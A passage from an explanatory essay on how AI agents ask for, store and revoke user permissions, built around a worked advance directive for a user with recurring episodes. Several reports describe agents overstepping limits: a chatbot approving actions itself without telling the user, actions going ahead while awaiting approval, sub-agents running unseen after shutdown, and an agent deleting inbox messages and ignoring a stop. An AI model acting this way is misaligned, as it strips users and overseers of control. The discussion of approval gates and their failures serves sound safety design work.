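| My wishes at the time | A prediction is not evidence that I lack capacity. |
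| End date | This permission ends after three years unless I renew it. |

Someone who wants a roboagent would have to change the first and fifth lines, name the system, and appoint a human in case the law doesn't recognise it or the company withdraws it. Someone who wants no AI involvement could write "nobody may use AI to predict my wishes", and should say whether this also rules out using AI to search her records for things she actually said. She should tell her relatives too, since any of them could privately ask a chatbot what she would want. The hardest case is a patient who left no instructions about AI. Earp's 2024 paper lists several options for patients who never gave permission, including asking their relatives or not using the tool, but doesn't choose between them.

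A predictor could also help while the person can still correct it. Earp and colleagues welcome Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that a P4 draft a directive for the person to edit and approve. By signing it, she would make the prediction her own choice. But in nine cases in the Singapore study, people came to agree with ACPAgent's answer moments after choosing the opposite. She should therefore write down her own answers before seeing the draft, and discuss any differences with another person before signing.

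## How should an AI system ask for, store and cancel advance consent?

Even a carefully drafted directive depends on software to store it, act on it and eventually stop acting on it. AI agents already do this with standing permissions, such as "always allow" for opening a folder or sending email, so their track record gives some indication of how they would handle Maya's instructions.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 research papers and open-source systems that let users set their own rules for an agent. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission after granting it, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other systems learn rules from what the user approves but provide no way to undo them.

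Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These generally let users edit permissions, but with gaps. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, offered no way to withdraw access to a folder once a user had granted it. New sessions started without that access, but old ones kept it. The Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user, even when set to "Needs approval".

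Even a permission that people can withdraw is a risk if they forget it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined eight agents that programmers use and found that approvals could stay in force after the situation that justified them had ended. They measured how quickly old approvals accumulated in four of the agents, using ordinary tasks in which each approval made sense when the user gave it. After 64 tasks, between 11% and 100% of the actions that would originally have needed approval no longer did. One agent reached 100% after a single task.

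### Why pressing "stop" may not stop everything

Suppose Daniel asks an agent to plan a weekend in Lisbon. It passes the hotel search to a second agent, run by another company, along with a credential (a digital key that lets software use an account). On Tuesday evening Daniel changes his mind and presses "stop". The effect depends on how far each piece of work has got:

1. *Work that hasn't started.* The agent drops its plan to buy museum tickets tomorrow. This is the easy case.
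2. *Queued work.* The airline has already accepted a request to book a seat at midnight. Stopping the agent doesn't withdraw the request. *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that pending actions continue even if the AI company halts the model itself.
3. *Delegated work.* The second agent still has its credential and may not know that Daniel has cancelled. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns of sub-agents that keep running, unseen, after someone shuts down the agent in charge.
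4. *Work with an unknown outcome.* The agent asked for a hotel room, but the connection failed before the hotel replied. Cancelling prevents a second request without revealing whether the first one succeeded.
5. *Finished work.* The hotel already has Daniel's passport number. As Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out, withdrawing access can't recall information that someone has already received.

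Cutting off every agent involved could also go too far. If the hotel agent also works for Daniel's brother, it still has valid authority from the brother. *VERA* (2026) proposes withdrawing authority only from agents that have no other valid source of it.

Stop controls may be unreliable. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the pause, cancel and time-limit controls in six widely used toolkits for building agents, and none consistently prevented further actions. In 215 of 1,200 runs with real AI models, an action went ahead while the agent was supposed to be waiting for approval. On more realistic tasks, the models made changes one at a time, which hid the flaw, so everyday failures are probably much rarer.

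After a stop, users also need to know which actions were completed and which were cancelled. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), which analyses public reports of trouble with coding agents, recommends keeping a lasting, visible record of this. The agent also needs an accurate account of the stop. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a stop that reached the model as "denied, do not retry". With that message, the agent would treat Daniel's change of mind about one weekend as a standing refusal.

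### What the proposed remedies leave unsolved

The simplest remedy for forgotten consent is an expiry date, and the strictest version ends consent when the task ends. Zhang's team counted how often a harmful action went ahead because an earlier approval covered it. For the four AI models with a clear effect, this happened in 11% to 35% of test cases when an approval covered a whole tool, and in none when consent ended with the task.

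A rule that consent always ends with the task would make advance directives impossible. Maya signs in March for a night in October, so her consent has to last beyond the context in which she gave it. Even a six-month limit would end her alert in September, just before she needs it. Letting consent expire also doesn't cancel a request that an outside service has already accepted.

An AI system needs to remind people about old permissions sooner than about old restrictions, because a forgotten permission can do more harm. If Maya forgets that she let the system message her sister, it could reveal something private, whereas a forgotten spending limit might delay a laptop purchase.

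Even narrow approvals carry some risk. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, approvals for one exact item let harmful actions through in 1% to 4% of cases, because the circumstances around an identical action can change. Narrow rules can also fail to capture why a user refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, observes that agents look for another method when a user denies permission. This helps if the user objected only to the method, but not if they objected to the goal. For example, an agent barred from buying Maya's recording equipment outright might suggest paying in instalments, even if she meant to rule out the purchase altogether.

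*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that authority should shrink as agents pass it on, so Daniel's hotel agent could book a room but not read his email. Agents would have standing permissions for routine work that is easy to reverse. For serious work, they would get access only for the immediate task, with a human approving it where appropriate. Approval at the time suits Daniel, who is available and thinking clearly. Maya's alert is serious and irreversible, but she wrote it for a night when her approval would mean little.

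Smaller permissions can still combine to allow more than the user wanted. Zhou and Zhang give the example of two agents that are each allowed to buy one item and together buy two, although the user wanted only one. Their solution is a shared count, against which an agent must reserve a purchase before making it.

The most thorough proposal, from Zhu and Wang (2026) in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tries to stop all work that stems from one grant of authority. The system would first retire the grant so that no agent could issue new authority under it. Every service that might still act would then put up a barrier against work that depends on the grant, and account for any work it had already accepted. Finally, the system would report that the work had stopped, that some was still running, or that its status was unknown. In a small set of test runs, cancelling alone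 let a scheduled action through, and so did retiring the grant without barriers. Retiring the grant and using barriers together blocked the action.

The system can't confirm that everything has stopped unless every service involved gives it a way to check. It can't undo anything either, but telling Daniel that it doesn't know would be better for him than a false confirmation, because he would know to ring the hotel.

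### Eight rules from the directive record

People working with psychiatric directives have faced similar problems for much longer, and their experience suggests eight rules for AI. Nobody has tested these rules together in an AI product. In the table below, "tested" means an experiment measured something close to the rule in another setting, and "inferred" means the case for the rule comes from law, interviews or argument.

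Research on AI agents also supports providing an appeal and a log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) asks designers whether a user can contest a completed action, and whether the records contain enough to settle the dispute. But *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, warns that logs can themselves become a form of surveillance. It suggests layered logs, with limits on who can see each part and how long it is kept.

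| Rule | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Name specific signs | Dutch interviews in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, where "a bit of excitement" proved too vague | Inferred |
| Let the signer choose how to cancel | Washington's statute | Inferred |
| Cap how long each measure lasts | Washington's statute; task-only consent in the study by Zhang and colleagues | Tested for AI permissions, inferred for restrictions |
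| Require renewal | Sharman's finding that people often don't notice their wishes have changed | Inferred from a measured memory error |
| Use an outside witness | Dutch capacity checks; Anderson's "rights advocate" | Inferred |
| Give a contact a copy | Washington State crises, in which staff consulted a directive more often if it named a proxy | Observed, not tested |
| Offer an appeal | Washington's court review; *Authorization Architectures* | Inferred |
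| Keep a log | *Authorization Architectures*; Jenkins and colleagues | Inferred |

The best-tested part of using psychiatric directives is helping people write them, as in the French trial with peer workers. Maya's witness should therefore help her think through the form as well as watch her sign it.

### Maya's directive on one page

Maya's original instructions would break most of these rules. With an advocate's help, she could rewrite them as follows.

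| Part | Maya's entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Starts on 12 March and ends after a year unless I renew it with a witness. Remind me about the alert after six months. |
| Spending, all year | If an order would take my spending through you above £500 in any seven days, hold it for a week and then ask me again. My sister may release it sooner or hold it for one more week. |
| Mission, all year | Don't discuss the idea that I have been chosen to save people. Prayer, church and religion in general are fine. |
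| My signs | Less than four hours' sleep on three nights running, according to my watch, and more than 30 messages to you between midnight and 5 a.m. on one of them. |
| Alert | When both signs appear, text my sister at 8 a.m.: "Maya's signs have appeared. Please ring her." Don't include my messages. Tell me when you have sent it. |
| Cancelling the spending limit | I can cancel at any time, but the limit stays for another 14 days. |
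| Cancelling the mission ban | I need an hour's call with an advocate, the same as when I set it up. |
| Cancelling the alert | One tap ends it at once. Tell my sister only that alerts have stopped. |
| Exception | Nothing here may stop me from getting help if a life could be in danger. |
| Witness | An advocate with no link to the company showed me the message I will probably send in October and explained what it will and won't cancel. |
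| Copies | My sister, my clinic and my bank, where I have also set a card limit. |
| Appeal | If I dispute a hold or an alert, someone outside the company checks the log within two days. |
| Log | Record what triggered each step and when, but not my full messages. Delete it after a year. |
| New provider | My old permissions end the day I leave. The new assistant must tell me which lines it can't follow. |

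The three cancellation rules differ because the harms differ. She can immediately end the permission to send alerts because an alert can't be unsent, but a two-week delay in lifting the spending limit is tolerable. The call to cancel the mission ban takes no more time than the call to set it up, because the European rule is that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

The spending limit applies to her weekly total because a limit on single orders would let her place ten orders of £499. It also applies all year, so the assistant doesn't have to judge her health before holding an order.

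The alert depends on detecting an episode, and requiring both signs reduces false alarms. Suppose each sign appears by chance on one healthy day in 20. Using either sign alone would cause about 18 false alerts a year (365 ÷ 20), while requiring both would cause about one (365 ÷ 400) if the signs were unrelated. The real number would be higher because a deadline can lead to both less sleep and more messages at night. Requiring both signs also misses more episodes. If each sign appears in 90% of episodes, both would appear in about 81%.

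### Four tests of the form

In October Maya has a true relapse. She sleeps for three hours a night and sends the assistant 50 messages before dawn. At eight on the third morning, it texts her sister. That afternoon Maya orders £6,000 of recording equipment, and ordinary software holds the order because of its price. She types that she no longer agrees to any of this. The assistant tells her that the spending limit will end in 14 days, offers her a call about the mission ban, and lets her switch off further alerts, though her sister has already rung.

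The form protects Maya for two weeks at most. Both the hold and the spending limit end on the seventeenth day, when she may still be ill. Until then she can shop without the assistant, though her bank's limit may block some of those payments. The mission ban is the weakest part, because she might get around it by calling the mission "the project" or opening another chatbot. If she had switched off the alert on the second day, her sister would have heard only that alerts had stopped, which might have been enough to make her call.

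*A false alarm.* Maya spends three late nights in May on a grant application, checking each paragraph with the assistant. Both signs appear, and her worried sister rings. Nothing else changes, because the other two instructions don't depend on the signs. Maya has one awkward phone call and loses some privacy, but after several such calls her sister may stop responding.

The spending limit can also block Maya's purchases when she is well. If she needs a £900 flight to a funeral and her sister is asleep, the seat may sell before anyone releases the order, and an appeal that takes two days would be too late.

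*A sincere change of mind.* The following January, Maya is well and has joined a religious community. She now believes she has been called to help people, and wants to discuss it. She books the call, and the advocate asks the same questions as in March. The ban ends that day, whether or not the advocate shares her faith. The assistant then lists any other services that stored the instruction and shows which have confirmed its removal.

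The advocate can't establish in an hour's call whether the assistant helped to change Maya's mind, and a log without her full messages may not be enough to tell. The advocate also doesn't assess Maya's capacity, so Maya could probably get the ban lifted in the same way on the third day of an episode. A capacity assessment would make that harder, but Maya would then have to prove her competence before she could talk about her religion, even when she is well.

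*A change of provider.* In July Maya switches to a cheaper assistant. She can take the form with her, but the new company never agreed to follow it. The new assistant may be unable to hold orders or read data from her watch, and it may interpret the mission ban differently. The form includes a request to list any lines the assistant can't follow, but the company has no clear legal duty to provide that list. The worst outcome would be for the assistant to accept the form and then ignore it, because Maya and her sister would think the alert was working. They could check by asking for a test alert.

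If she deletes her old provider's app without ending its permissions, the provider may continue to receive her sleep data and could still text her sister. An update can also change how the assistant behaves, even if she stays with the same company. After each major update, she could send it the message she expects to write in October and see whether it still follows her instructions.

### Would people just click "yes"?

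A system that keeps asking for consent soon gets careless answers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people stop paying close attention over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems involving agents and people's files, and in 80 of them approval was automatic.

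In a test by Anthropic, human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an automated reviewer caught 937 (89%), according to the software site Hyrax. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, but the decline is what one would expect if the testers were getting tired.

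Setting rules in advance may not avoid this, even though it should. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group judged every action, a second judged only those that an automated reviewer referred to them, and a third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

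The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that judged everything and 54% in the group with the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. They still felt about as much in control as the others. The study had no real stakes and doesn't explain why they approved so many, but it shows that choosing "ask" can postpone a decision without making it safer.

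The "Ask me first" option would be especially bad for Maya, because it would leave the decision to her in the middle of an episode. Before she chooses it, the interface should show her examples of what the assistant would ask and when, as Yan recommends. For each line of her form, she should have to either decide in March or name someone else to decide in October.

The company also chooses the interface's defaults and wording, and it may keep the only log. Claude's "Needs approval" setting shows how a label can make users think they have more control than they do. A company that profits from Maya's late-night conversations could comply with her form and still make "cancel" the brightest button on the screen. Copies kept outside the company would help her prove what she signed, and an auditor could check whether the assistant followed it, but neither would stop a misleading design from influencing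 her at the time.

### Who should hold the lock?

An instruction to an AI model is a weak safeguard. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Maya faces the opposite danger, that her assistant will obey her too readily in October. Even a model trained never to give in would be a limited safeguard because, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out, the user could shut it down.

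| Who enforces | What it does well | When it fails | Use in Maya's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Recognises a subject in unfamiliar words | She argues, rewords her request or changes chatbot | Mission ban |
| Ordinary software | Applies exact limits and ignores arguments | The action takes another route, or the rule needs interpretation | Spending limit, counting signs |
| Third party | Works independently of the AI company and may use judgement | The person is asleep or untrustworthy, or the institution is slow | Bank limit, sister's decisions, advocate's call |

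Ordinary software is the best choice for any rule it can check exactly. Khan built a gate outside the agent that every action must pass through before it takes effect. It blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond to each action. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes going further. The parties would write their agreement in a formal language, and before each action the agent would have to supply a machine-checkable proof that the action complies with the agreement.

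Both approaches protect only what they cover. Khan's gate works only if every action goes through it, and a contract works only for limits that can be defined. "No more than £500 in seven days" is easy to define, but "my mission" is not. Software that relies on AI to interpret a rule is also subject to the AI's mistakes. Yan also built a system in which a model sorted an agent's tools into plain categories, such as spending and deleting, so that software could apply the user's rules. When the rule was "never", the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

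A third party is useful where software lacks the access or judgment it needs. Maya's bank can limit card payments that never pass through her assistant, and her sister can tell whether unusual spending is for a funeral or part of a spree. But each third party adds a weakness. The bank may not offer the limit Maya wants, and her sister could misuse the power to hold an order.

A certification body could check that companies keep such promises. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that online platforms should have to admit certified agents to their users' accounts, but could exclude agents that failed the certification standard. That standard could include honouring a user's advance limits. The proposal also requires that users be able to end an agent's access. Certifiers would therefore have to distinguish removing an agent, which Maya should always be able to do, from making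 it lift her spending limit immediately.
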